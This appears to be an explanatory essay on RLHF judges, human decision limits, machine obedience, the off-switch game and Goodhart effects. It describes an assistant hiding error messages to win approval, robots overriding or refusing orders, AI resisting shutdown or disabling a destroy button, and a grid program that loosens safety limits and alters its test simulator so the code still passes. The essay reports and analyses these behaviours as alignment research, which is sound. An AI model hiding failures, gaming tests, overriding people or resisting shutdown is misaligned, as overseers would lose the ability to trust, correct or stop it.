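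Suppose a successful installation with a clean log is worth 10 points to a human judge. A failure with a visible error message is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden message is worth −2, because she will find out too late. When she sees a clean log, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked, so she values it at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8 points. After a failure, an assistant trained on her preferences will hide the message, because hiding it looks 8.8 points better to her than showing it, although it is actually 2 points worse.

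The assistant also changes what it does after a success. Suppose it can print a long log that proves the installation worked, but reading the log takes time that she values at 1 point. A success with the log is worth 9 points and looks to her like 9, while a success without it is worth 10 but looks like 8.8. So the assistant prints the log every time it succeeds. Lang and colleagues call the hidden error deceptive inflation and the needless log overjustification. They prove that if what happens fully determines what the judge sees, and training has unlimited comparisons, any resulting behaviour that is worse than the best possible must show at least one of the two. The proof does not require the AI to intend to deceive anyone.

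A designer who knew what the judge believed could correct for it. If a visible failure counts as 0, her opinion of a clean log reveals that

$$0.9 \times (\text{value of success}) + 0.1 \times (\text{value of hidden failure}) = 8.8$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The values could be 10 and −2, or about 9.8 and 0. Showing her a hidden failure with the message restored would settle which pair is correct. Lang and colleagues prove that correcting for a judge's beliefs determines what the judge wants in some situations, but in others the remaining ambiguity allows unlimited losses.

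Nobody can write down what a real judge believes about everything an AI might have done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling the judge's beliefs as a short list of features instead, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, judges watching a video sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be grasping the ball but was only in front of it. If designers knew what those judges believed, they could reward actual grasping. Designers do not have a list of the features a judge thinks in terms of, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models in its place, though this still needs testing.

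### When designers may correct a judge

These corrections replace what a judge said with what she would supposedly have said under better conditions. Whether that is legitimate depends on why anyone asked her. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a judge can have:

- As an extension of the designers, she applies their standards to cases they have no time to judge.
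- As a source of evidence, she helps them find out something, either a fact or what a community thinks.
- As an authority, she helps decide how the AI should behave, because she belongs to a representative group of the people it will affect.

Designers may freely overrule a judge who only stands in for them. OpenAI's researchers described their InstructGPT project this way, saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected judges based on how well the judges' labels agreed with their own.

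When a judge gives evidence about a fact, designers should take her answer seriously but may discount it if they have good reason to think she is mistaken. The correct dose of a medicine does not depend on how many judges overlooked its interaction with a painkiller. The Linda problem also has a right answer, so lowering β for a biased judgement is easy to defend. But when a judge gives evidence about a community's views, such as whether people find a joke offensive, an ill-considered reaction may be what the designers need to know about.

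The case for correcting judgements is weakest when the judges have authority, a role Coyne suggests for questions such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. An authority's decision counts because of who made it, even if the designers think it is wrong. Giving it less weight because an AI rates it as irrational would defeat the purpose of asking. Xing's "true difference" is also hard to define here, because Xing measures it by the standard that those commissioning the judgement want the judge to apply.

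Designers can help judges in any of these roles by giving them more time, the complete log or a fair sample of the AI's behaviour before they decide. Reweighting an answer afterwards requires a standard independent of the judge, which only some questions have. Coyne warns that companies may present their judges as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of the outcome. The company would then seem to share responsibility for any harm with people who had little say.

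## Whether a more capable machine must allow for human limitations

Designers can correct a judge's answers before an AI goes into use. Once it is in use, people give it instructions and work alongside it, and nobody corrects their mistakes first. Even a very capable machine that makes few mistakes of its own has to allow for theirs, because its skill at pursuing an objective does not make the people around it any better at choosing, giving orders or finishing what it started.

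Human limits may matter when a machine interprets people, when it decides whether to follow an order, and when it acts alongside them. These are separate claims, because a machine can allow for human limits in one of these situations and not in another. For example, a robot might walk at its elderly owner's pace but follow every order to the letter, without considering whether the owner's limits affected the order.

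### Interpreting people

The claim about interpretation follows from three premises. A machine learns what people want from what they say and do. Their words and actions reflect their limits as well as their wants. Extra computing power does not separate the two influences.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the premise about computing power, because the theorem holds even for a machine that knows what a person would do in every situation. But the premise that machines learn from behaviour does not always apply, because people can write down some objectives, such as winning at chess, and a machine does not need to infer those.

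A capable machine might also learn to allow for human limits without special help. Language models have processed an enormous amount of writing by and about people, including a good deal of psychology, so they could have learned how people actually choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 9,831 choices between gambles from an earlier psychology study, in which at least 15 people had answered each problem. A person might choose, for example, between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The gamble pays $5 on average, so a person who cared only about average winnings would always take it.

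Liu and colleagues asked five language models to predict which option a participant would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule "take the higher average payoff", while people's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. The more capable models predicted more rational choices. The correlation with the rule was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B, 0.80 for the larger Llama-3-70B, and 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people had been.

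A person who takes the certain $4 may dislike risk, so her choice is not necessarily a mistake. The model is wrong about her in either case, and if it managed her savings on the assumption that she maximises average payoffs, it would take risks she does not want.

Liu and colleagues then had the models infer the preferences behind 47 observed choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that people drew from the same choices. People also assume that others choose rationally, even though they do not choose that way themselves. This makes the error hard to catch in training, because a judge who rates an assistant's interpretation of someone's behaviour will tend to approve of it if she would have interpreted the behaviour the same way.

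Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on these gambles and made it about as accurate as specialised models of human choice. So a machine can learn how people choose by training on their choices, but in these tests better reasoning alone was not enough.

### Whether newer models make the same mistake

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports the same error in a number-guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average, usually two-thirds, wins. If everyone else picks at random, the average is 50 and the best choice is 33. A player who expects the others to work that out picks 22, and one who expects everyone to reason without limit picks 0. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) uses this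 game because the game is designed to study how many of these steps a player takes.

People take only a few steps of reasoning. If their guesses average 36, the target is 24, and a machine that picks 0 will lose to someone who picks 22. According to HSE University, the AI models often lost by playing "too smart", whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among these models, so models from 2025 still made this mistake.

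Other recent studies test what the models themselves would choose, which matters if a machine predicts people by working out what it would do in their place. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people. In one task, players saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed which colour hid a coin, and decided how much to bet. People bet about a quarter of their points when the split was 6 to 4 and raised their bets sharply as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds, so either model would predict people's bets badly if it based the predictions on its own.

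But the newest models are not consistently more rational than people. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that advanced models often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs but became more human-like in tasks about preferences. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard and a premium product. Like people, the models picked the premium product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat.

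One economic theory explains this shift in people as a change in attention from price to quality. The researchers could test that explanation in ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both less sensitivity to price and more sensitivity to quality. A model that used its own reactions as a guide to people might therefore predict a choice correctly but predict wrongly when the price changed. Sun and colleagues also found that neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the models more human-like.

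None of these three studies asked a model to predict what people would do, so they give only indirect evidence about whether the most capable models of 2026 still overestimate human rationality.

### Orders that do not serve the person who gives them

A machine that interprets someone well still has to decide what to do when her order conflicts with its interpretation. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which should certainly let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

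The case for disobedience is that people sometimes give orders that do not serve them, and a machine can sometimes recognise such orders and do better for them by acting on their preferences instead. Suppose a woman orders tea or coffee from a robot every morning. One drink is worth 1 point more to her than the other, but the robot does not know which. She makes random errors with β = 1, so she orders the better drink 73% of the time. A robot that always obeys will bring her the better drink at that same rate, however long it serves her.

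A robot that infers her preference can improve. Each time she orders a drink, the robot multiplies its odds that she prefers that drink by e, or about 2.7. After three orders of tea, the odds are about 20 to 1 that she prefers tea. If she then orders coffee, the odds fall to 7.4 to 1, which still favours tea, so the robot brings tea.

Milli and colleagues prove in general that, if a robot's model of a person is right, a robot that acts on its average estimate of her reward function does at least as well for her, on average, as one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if she never errs. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her. The more errors she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

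### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

Suppose her preference depends on how she slept. After a good night she prefers tea by 1 point. After a bad night, which happens one night in five, she prefers coffee by 3 points and orders it 95% of the time. A robot that ignores sleep sees her order tea 59% of the time, concludes that she prefers tea, and brings tea every morning. Over five mornings, she loses 3 points compared with getting the better drink each day. With an obedient robot she loses about 1.2. With a robot that knows how she slept and has learned her preferences, she loses nothing.

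In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found the same pattern. Robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. A robot that considers sleep, the weather and the day of the week can usually find some preference that would make an order sensible, so it is more likely to obey. A designer who is unsure what matters to someone should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

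A wrong β matters less, but it can still change what the robot does. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that its new owner prefers tea, because most of its previous owners did, and the new owner orders coffee twice. If the robot assumes β = 1, the two orders shift the odds by a factor of 7.4, which is not quite enough to change its mind, and it brings tea. If it assumes β = 2, the factor is 55, and it brings coffee.

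A robot can avoid this problem by ignoring its starting odds and acting on the maximum likelihood estimate, the preferences that make her orders most probable. In the example, this robot brings coffee whatever β it assumes. Milli and colleagues prove that β doesn't affect the robot's choice in their general model either, because changing it scales all of her estimated preferences together without changing their ranking. This robot performs somewhat worse when its model is right, but behaves more reliably when its β is wrong.

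This robot will also follow a person's first order if any preferences in its model could justify it. Milli and colleagues use this to detect features missing from the model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have refused many of them, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and barely worsened them when none were.

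The protection against a wrong β covers only the rate of random errors, and Milli and colleagues recognise that people's errors are not purely random. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

### The off-switch game

People need a machine to obey an order to stop more than any other order. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, examines when a robot trying to serve a person has a reason to let her switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to her by proposing the action and letting her decide whether to allow it.

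Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise, and she makes the wrong decision at rate e. If the robot defers, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the average result is

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10p - 10e$$

Acting at once yields 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, and switching off yields 0, so acting is at least as good as switching off when p is at least 0.5. In that case, deferring is best if e is below 1 − p. When p is below 0.5, deferring is best if e is below p.

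| Chance that the action is good | Her error rate | Acting yields | Deferring yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 4 | 6 |
| 70% | 40% | 4 | 3 |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 2% | 9 | 9.3 |

If the robot acts, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so it should defer when the person is less likely than that to be wrong. A more capable robot will often be more certain, so it will have less reason to defer unless she also makes fewer errors. If its certainty is justified, she benefits when it defers less.

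The simple rule assumes that a good action gains her as much as a bad one loses her. Suppose a bad action would lose her 100 points instead of 10. With p at 95% and e at 10%, acting now yields 4.5 points on average and deferring yields about 8.1. The robot should defer to her even though she is wrong twice as often as it is, because she will catch most of the rare bad actions.

The robot must also know her error rate. If it believes that she errs 40% of the time when she errs only 10%, then at p = 70% it will act without asking her, and she will get 4 points on average instead of 6. A single rate can also be misleading. Someone who is tired may approve every request, so all her errors are bad actions she failed to stop, and the robot gains nothing by asking her.

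Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), raised a more serious objection: the robot has an incentive to accept shutdown only if its model is right, and a programming error in the model can remove that incentive. Suppose an error makes the robot put p at 95% when actions of this kind are good only 60% of the time. With e at 10%, it calculates 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. In reality, acting yields 2 on average and deferring yields 5. The argument for deferring can therefore fail when the machine's model is wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. Carey argued for systems that would accept shutdown under weaker assumptions, such as that one small part of the program, verified by engineers, works correctly.

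*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) models a person who never makes an error of reasoning but lacks some of the machine's information. She may stop a good action because she cannot see why it is good. The best strategy for the two of them can therefore require the machine to act without asking in some situations. Whether the machine should defer depends on what the person can see as well as on how well she reasons.

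### Playing chess with a weaker partner

A person's limits may affect what a machine should do even if it knows exactly what she wants and she never gives it a bad order. If the result depends on what both of them do, and she will not always find the best next step, the action that would be best with a perfect partner may not be best with her.

Suppose a chess engine and a beginner play on the same side, and a coin toss decides which of them makes the move after the engine's. The engine can choose a brilliant move that gives them a 90% chance of winning if it is followed up correctly and 30% if it is not. The beginner will find the right follow-up a third of the time. The engine can also choose a plain move that gives them a 75% chance whoever plays next. The brilliant move gives them a 90% chance if the engine plays next and 50% if the beginner does, which averages to 70%, so the plain move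 is better.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this idea with chess programs. They paired a strong player, the superhuman open-source engine Leela, with a weak one, Maia, a program trained to imitate roughly the bottom fifth of players on the website Lichess. In one game, called tag team, each side had one strong and one weak player, who could not consult each other, and a coin toss before each move decided which of them would make it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong player named a type of piece and the weak player chose a move with it.

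The researchers built three partners for Maia. One searches ahead using only Maia's own judgements of moves and positions. Another simulates what the players might do over the next two moves and picks the move with the best average result. The third is Leela after further training on 10,000 team games. Each took the strong player's place on a team against Leela and another copy of Maia. In the table, a draw counts as half a win:

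| Strong player on the team | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using Maia's judgements | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Simulation of the next two moves | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Leela retrained on team games | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second copy of Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three partners were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, yet their teams beat Leela's. The contrast is most striking for the search-based program, which lost almost every game it played alone against Leela. The last row rules out the explanation that weaker players simply make better partners for weak players.

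Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a side's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the simulating partner's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, reducing that chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points compared with 1.16. But its weak teammate's moves reduced it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak teammate. The gain from the teammate's better moves was four times the loss from the partner's own.

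Much of this gain came from leading the opposing weak player into mistakes. A version of the simulating partner that only set traps for the opponent scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its teammate scored 57.0%. Both did better than Leela, but in these games a model of human error was more useful for exploiting people than for helping them. Whether such a model benefits people depends on the machine's objective.

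The partners' results also depended on the skill level they were designed for. When the researchers replaced both weak players with a stronger version of Maia, the simulating partner's score fell from 66.5% to 53.0%, and the score of the hand-and-brain version of the retrained Leela fell to 37.5%. Partners designed for the stronger Maia still beat Leela's team when they played with the weaker version. Hamade and colleagues suggest that a partner designed for weak players takes risks that stronger players can punish. In chess, at least, overestimating people's skill seems to do less harm than underestimating it.

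Knowing how well the weak player plays was not enough either. When the weak player was a limited version of the chess engine Stockfish, about as strong as Maia but with a very different style, the simulating partner and the retrained Leela both lost, scoring 44.0%. The simulating partner did better with a rough model of the right kind of player. The researchers paired it with 23 programs that each imitated one Lichess player, and gave it only a general model of players at about the same level. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team in 18 of the 23 cases.

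No people played in these games, so the study does not show how well such partners would suit real beginners. The rules also forced the strong player to leave about half the moves to a weaker partner. An engine that could make every move would not need to allow for that partner's weakness. The argument about joint action therefore applies only where people will keep doing part of the work, because they want to or because the machine cannot do it all.

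### How many choices to offer, and how to describe them

People also depend on machines for the options they choose between. A powerful machine could find thousands of holidays, treatments or investments for someone who has time to compare only a few. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) studies a machine whose objective is to preserve people's power to reach whatever goals they might have, without trying to learn which goals those are.

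Suppose the machine offers k options, each leading to a different outcome, and the person picks according to the Boltzmann model. If one outcome is worth 1 point to her and the others nothing, her chance of picking it is

$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

Every extra option gives her another goal that she could reach, but also another way to miss the one she wants. Heitzig and Potham measure her power by adding up C<sup>ζ</sup> over all her possible goals and taking the logarithm to base 2. The number ζ is greater than 1, so goals that she can reach reliably count for more. The number of options that gives her the most power is then about

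$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number of options is about 6. Six options give her 1.09 units of power, while two give 0.63 and twenty give 0.65, so a long list leaves her about as badly off as a very short one. She should get more options if she is better at choosing, and at β = 3 the best number is about 19.

The result also depends on how much reliability matters. If ζ were 1, more options would always add to her power, however badly she chose. The model is crude, because an option she would never consider is as likely to distract her as any other irrelevant one. A machine that put the most relevant options first could probably offer a longer list without overwhelming her.

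Heitzig and Potham use similar reasoning to work out how many times a machine should ask for confirmation. If someone gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the machine obeys at once, it does the wrong thing 10% of the time. If it instead asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever her two answers differ, it does the wrong thing only 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%, of the time, assuming her errors are independent and occur at the same rate. More confirmations would make mistakes rarer, but they would also cause delay and give her more chances to reject a correct order by accident. With a 10% error rate and a small penalty for delay, the machine should ask for one confirmation, according to their formula.

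A machine needs to know how well people choose before it can judge what a list of options is worth to someone, even if it has no idea what that person wants. The argument for allowing for human limitations therefore does not depend on inferring anyone's preferences.

The wording of advice can matter too. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) compares simulated readers who decide rationally with simulated readers who have human-like biases. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rational readers chose correctly 79.3% of the time and the biased ones 72.4%. In a test where every model conveyed the same information, small models still left a gap between the two groups, which suggests that wording alone can lead people to worse decisions. Larger models left no significant gap. More capable models may therefore already allow for some human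 limits in how they write, although this study also used simulated readers.

### The objection from paternalism

Allowing for people's limits can easily turn into deciding for them. A machine that treats an order only as evidence of what someone wants may overrule a person who meant exactly what she said. Even when the machine is right about what would be good for her, she may want to make the decision herself.

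In the tea and coffee example, only the drink counted. When the woman ordered coffee and the odds were 7.4 to 1 that she preferred tea, bringing tea gained her 0.76 points on average. If being overruled takes away more than 0.76 points, the robot should bring the coffee. Part of the reply to the objection is therefore to count deciding for oneself as one of the things a person wants. For small matters such as a drink, this will often mean that the robot should obey.

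A machine can allow for human limitations in many ways without overruling anyone. Offering a shorter list, asking for confirmation, or playing a plain chess move that a beginner can follow up may help someone achieve her aim. A machine that ignores these limitations also makes judgements about people. If a man who is trying to stop drinking asks his robot for a beer, and the robot takes the order as proof of what is best for him, it is quite possibly wrong.

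Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, discuss a robot that refuses to bring beer to its owner because he is an alcoholic. They argue that a machine should always give reasons for refusing, and that the user's right to override it should depend on the reason. The owner should be able to override a refusal that protects only himself, if he accepts responsibility for the result, but not one that protects bystanders, because they have not agreed to the risk.

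This is a sensible default, but the details are less convincing. Slavkovik and colleagues also let users override refusals made on ethical grounds, such as a robot's refusal to send phishing emails. Phishing harms people who have not agreed to it, so by their own reasoning about bystanders the refusal should stand. They say that a blind person should not be able to make a robot guide dog cross the road when a driver is about to run a red light, even though she is one of the people the dog is protecting. That exception makes sense if it depends on what she knows. She gave the order without knowing about the car and would withdraw it if she did, whereas the man who orders a beer knows what he is asking for.

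He wants different things at different times. Suppose a beer is worth 6 points to him and a sober morning, eight hours away, is worth 40. If he discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per hour, the morning is worth 40/9, or about 4.4 points, to him now, so he asks for the beer. If the beer took an hour to arrive, it would be worth only 3 points when he ordered it, and he would choose the sober morning. He could ask the robot in advance to make him wait an hour for any beer. The robot would then allow for his weakness, but he would have set the rule himself and could still choose the beer.

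The objection is harder to answer when the machine controls whether anyone can overrule it. Heitzig and Potham describe a machine that does not judge people's goals, yet they expect that it might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped people reach more of their goals. They also prove that, in a toy model, the machine would usually let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently reduce what she could do. This is more worrying than a refused beer, because the machine may be wrong about what is good for her and she can no longer get rid of it. Her right to shut the machine down is safer as a separate rule than as a conclusion the machine draws from its estimate of her interests.

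## Why a machine that decides better can leave people worse off

In the office example, the robot that searched better increased the shortfall but did no net harm. A better search can also do net harm, depending largely on the kind of error in the proxy objective, the objective the machine pursues in place of the true one.

### Scores with random errors

Suppose a machine chooses an investment fund for a woman who has no time to study them. It compares the records of n funds and buys the one with the highest score, so a larger n means higher decision quality. A fund's true value is how much better it will serve her than leaving her money where it is. True values follow a standard normal distribution, so their average is 0 and about one fund in 44 has a true value above 2. A fund's score is its true value plus luck, which follows the same distribution and is independent of true value.

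The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. Scores are √2 times as spread out as true values, so the best score among 100 funds averages 3.55. On average, half of that score is true value and half is luck, so the fund the machine buys has an expected true value of 1.77.

| Funds compared | Best score | True value of the fund it buys | Best true value on offer | Shortfall |
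|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

The shortfall grows as the machine compares more funds, but so does her gain. With errors of this kind, she should want the most capable machine she can get.

Goodhart's law is a more pessimistic view, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern summed up as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) formalizes this as the correlation between the score and the true value among the top scorers. In the fund example, the correlation is 0.71 over all funds, 0.30 among the best-scoring 1% and 0.22 among the best-scoring 0.01%. The paper proves that when both distributions are normal, the correlation goes to zero as the top group shrinks, but extremely slowly.

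### Errors that are occasionally enormous

If luck is normally distributed, only about one fund in 32,000 has luck above 4. Extreme results are much more common in financial returns and many other things. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose luck has a heavy tail and exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. Then one fund in 100 has luck above 10, and one in 10,000 has luck above 100.

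Among 10,000 funds, the largest piece of luck is now typically about 120 and the second largest about 77, while the best true value is still about 3.9. So the machine buys the luckiest fund, which is hardly better than one picked at random. Its expected true value is about 0.27 when the machine compares 100 funds and 0.03 when it compares 10,000. The woman would do better with a weaker machine, although even the strong one does her no net harm.

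Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back to the average of all the options as the machine selects for higher and higher scores. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, the expected true value rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit.

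El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a similar result for correlations. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the score and the true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers. They call pushing the score any higher harmful, but in the fund example it is harmful only compared with stopping earlier. As a rough rule for thick-tailed errors, they suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

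A heavy tail can also defeat the usual safeguard in RLHF, the penalty for straying from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. This penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. If the errors in a reward model follow the same 1/x² rule, only one output in a million has an error above 1,000. Training that raises the share of such outputs to 1% increases the average reward by about 20 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If training instead led the chatbot to produce an output with an error above a million once every 100,000 times, the average reward would also rise by about 20 points, but the divergence would be just 0.00015. The reward can rise by any amount in this way without the chatbot's answers improving.

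Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. This is mildly reassuring, but both models were small, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Even when the tails are light, the errors can still depend on the quality of the text. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence is why other researchers have measured a fall in true quality as training pushed the reward higher.

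### A rare option that looks best and is worst

In a version of the example without luck, every fund's score equals its true value, except that one fund in 1,000 is a fraud. Frauds report the highest returns, and buying one is worth −100 to her. The machine buys a fraud whenever the n funds it compares include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>.

| Funds compared | Chance of buying a fraud | Expected value to her |
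|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | +0.66 |
| 10 | 1.0% | +0.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −62 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −100 |

She does best with a machine that compares five or six funds. If it compares more than 18, she would on average be better off without it. Yet the score is exactly right for 99.9% of funds, and a check of 100 random funds would find no errors nine times out of ten. The machine finds the wrongly scored funds because it searches for high scores, and those funds have the highest scores.

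Unlike luck, the error in this example depends on the true value, since the worst funds have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme model, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thickest where the true value is lowest. As the machine pushes the score up, the expected true value falls without limit.

Dependence can matter even when no error has a heavy tail. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal and the score is exact for every option worth more than 1 or less than −1. The mediocre options in between have normal errors with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from a truly excellent one. (Kwa and colleagues say that the expected true value tends to 0 in this example.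 A direct calculation gives 1, because the better of the mediocre options need slightly less error to get through. Either figure is a long way from the unlimited gains that independent errors would allow.)

Proofs that assume independence therefore give little reason to trust a real proxy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and classifies the possible effects by strength.

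### Which errors come from human limits

Kwa and colleagues list human biases among the reasons that learned rewards are wrong. Different human limits cause different kinds of error. When people judging a chatbot's answers make random mistakes, the resulting error is roughly normally distributed. A preference for long answers causes a consistent error, but a chatbot that exploits it may do little harm beyond wasting people's time.

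Failures that a judge cannot see, such as the software assistant's hidden error messages, are more like the frauds. Such failures may be rare among a weak chatbot's answers, but stronger training on the judge's approval makes the chatbot better at producing answers she approves of, including ones that fool her.

People can also change in response to the machine. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple recommendation system whose suggestions change its user's preferences, and find that optimising the measure can become harmful even in this setting. A test on past data would miss the problem, because the data does not change with the recommendations.

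### Objectives that leave something out

Human limits also restrict what goes into a machine's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) observe in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that engineering and cognitive constraints make it impractical to list everything a person cares about. They compare this to incomplete contracts in economics, which leave out many contingencies partly because thinking of them and writing them down is costly.

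In one model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. She always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited. One example is a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the limit on resources is that the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

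Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two quantities at 7 each, for a total of 16, and the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. If the system raises those two at the same pace and takes equally from the others, all four reach 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But the objective still rewards more revenue and engagement, so a capable system continues until those two are at about 7.1 each and the others are at 0. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

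The damage in this example stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. If an omitted attribute can keep falling, so can the total. Suppose that x points of revenue cost x²/20 points of well-being:

| Revenue gained | Well-being lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | +5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 80 | −40 |
| 100 | 500 | −400 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if each attribute brings diminishing returns and takes more and more resources to increase. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, a machine that keeps raising any fixed, incomplete objective towards its maximum will eventually push the person's utility below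 any given level. The result holds whichever attributes the designer included and whatever search method the machine uses.

Another assumption of the model is that giving up some of an omitted attribute always frees resources for the attributes in the objective. This is plausible when the resource is attention, money or land. But a chess engine that can only move pieces would not win more games by reducing anyone's well-being. A machine with more ways to act on the world has more opportunities to trade away things its objective leaves out, so the assumption probably becomes more realistic as machines become more capable.

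### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much a designer would have to tell a machine to make it safe when its objective is consequentialist. Such an objective depends only on outcomes, regardless of how the machine brings them about.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V<sup>†</sup>, set somewhere between two values. The higher one, the contemporary value, V<sub>0</sub>, is the best expected result from a machine that acts with no information about the world or about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would fall over and lie there, and people would keep roughly what they have now. The lower one, the primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result from a machine that understands the world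 perfectly but maximises an arbitrary objective. Such a machine would use all its ability to rearrange the world into something that nobody asked for, and Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be close to zero.

A catastrophe therefore need not mean extinction, and it happens because the machine is good at pursuing its objective. The paper's main example is a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and passing simulated safety tests. Random changes to the code would probably cause minor trouble at worst. A highly capable program could find that most outages are protective shutdowns and loosen the safety limits that trigger them, then alter the simulator so the code still passes. The risk of a serious blackout would grow even as the number of outages fell.

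A designer who thought of this trick in advance could rule it out, but there may be far too many tricks to list. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for the expected result to reach the safety threshold, the objective must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

$$\text{bits} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p} \times \left[ V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{w} + (1 - V^\dagger) \log_2 \frac{1 - V^\dagger}{1 - w} \right]$$

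Here w is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, there is an average chance, over all the ways the world might turn out, that a capable machine could bring it about. The highest of these averages is p.

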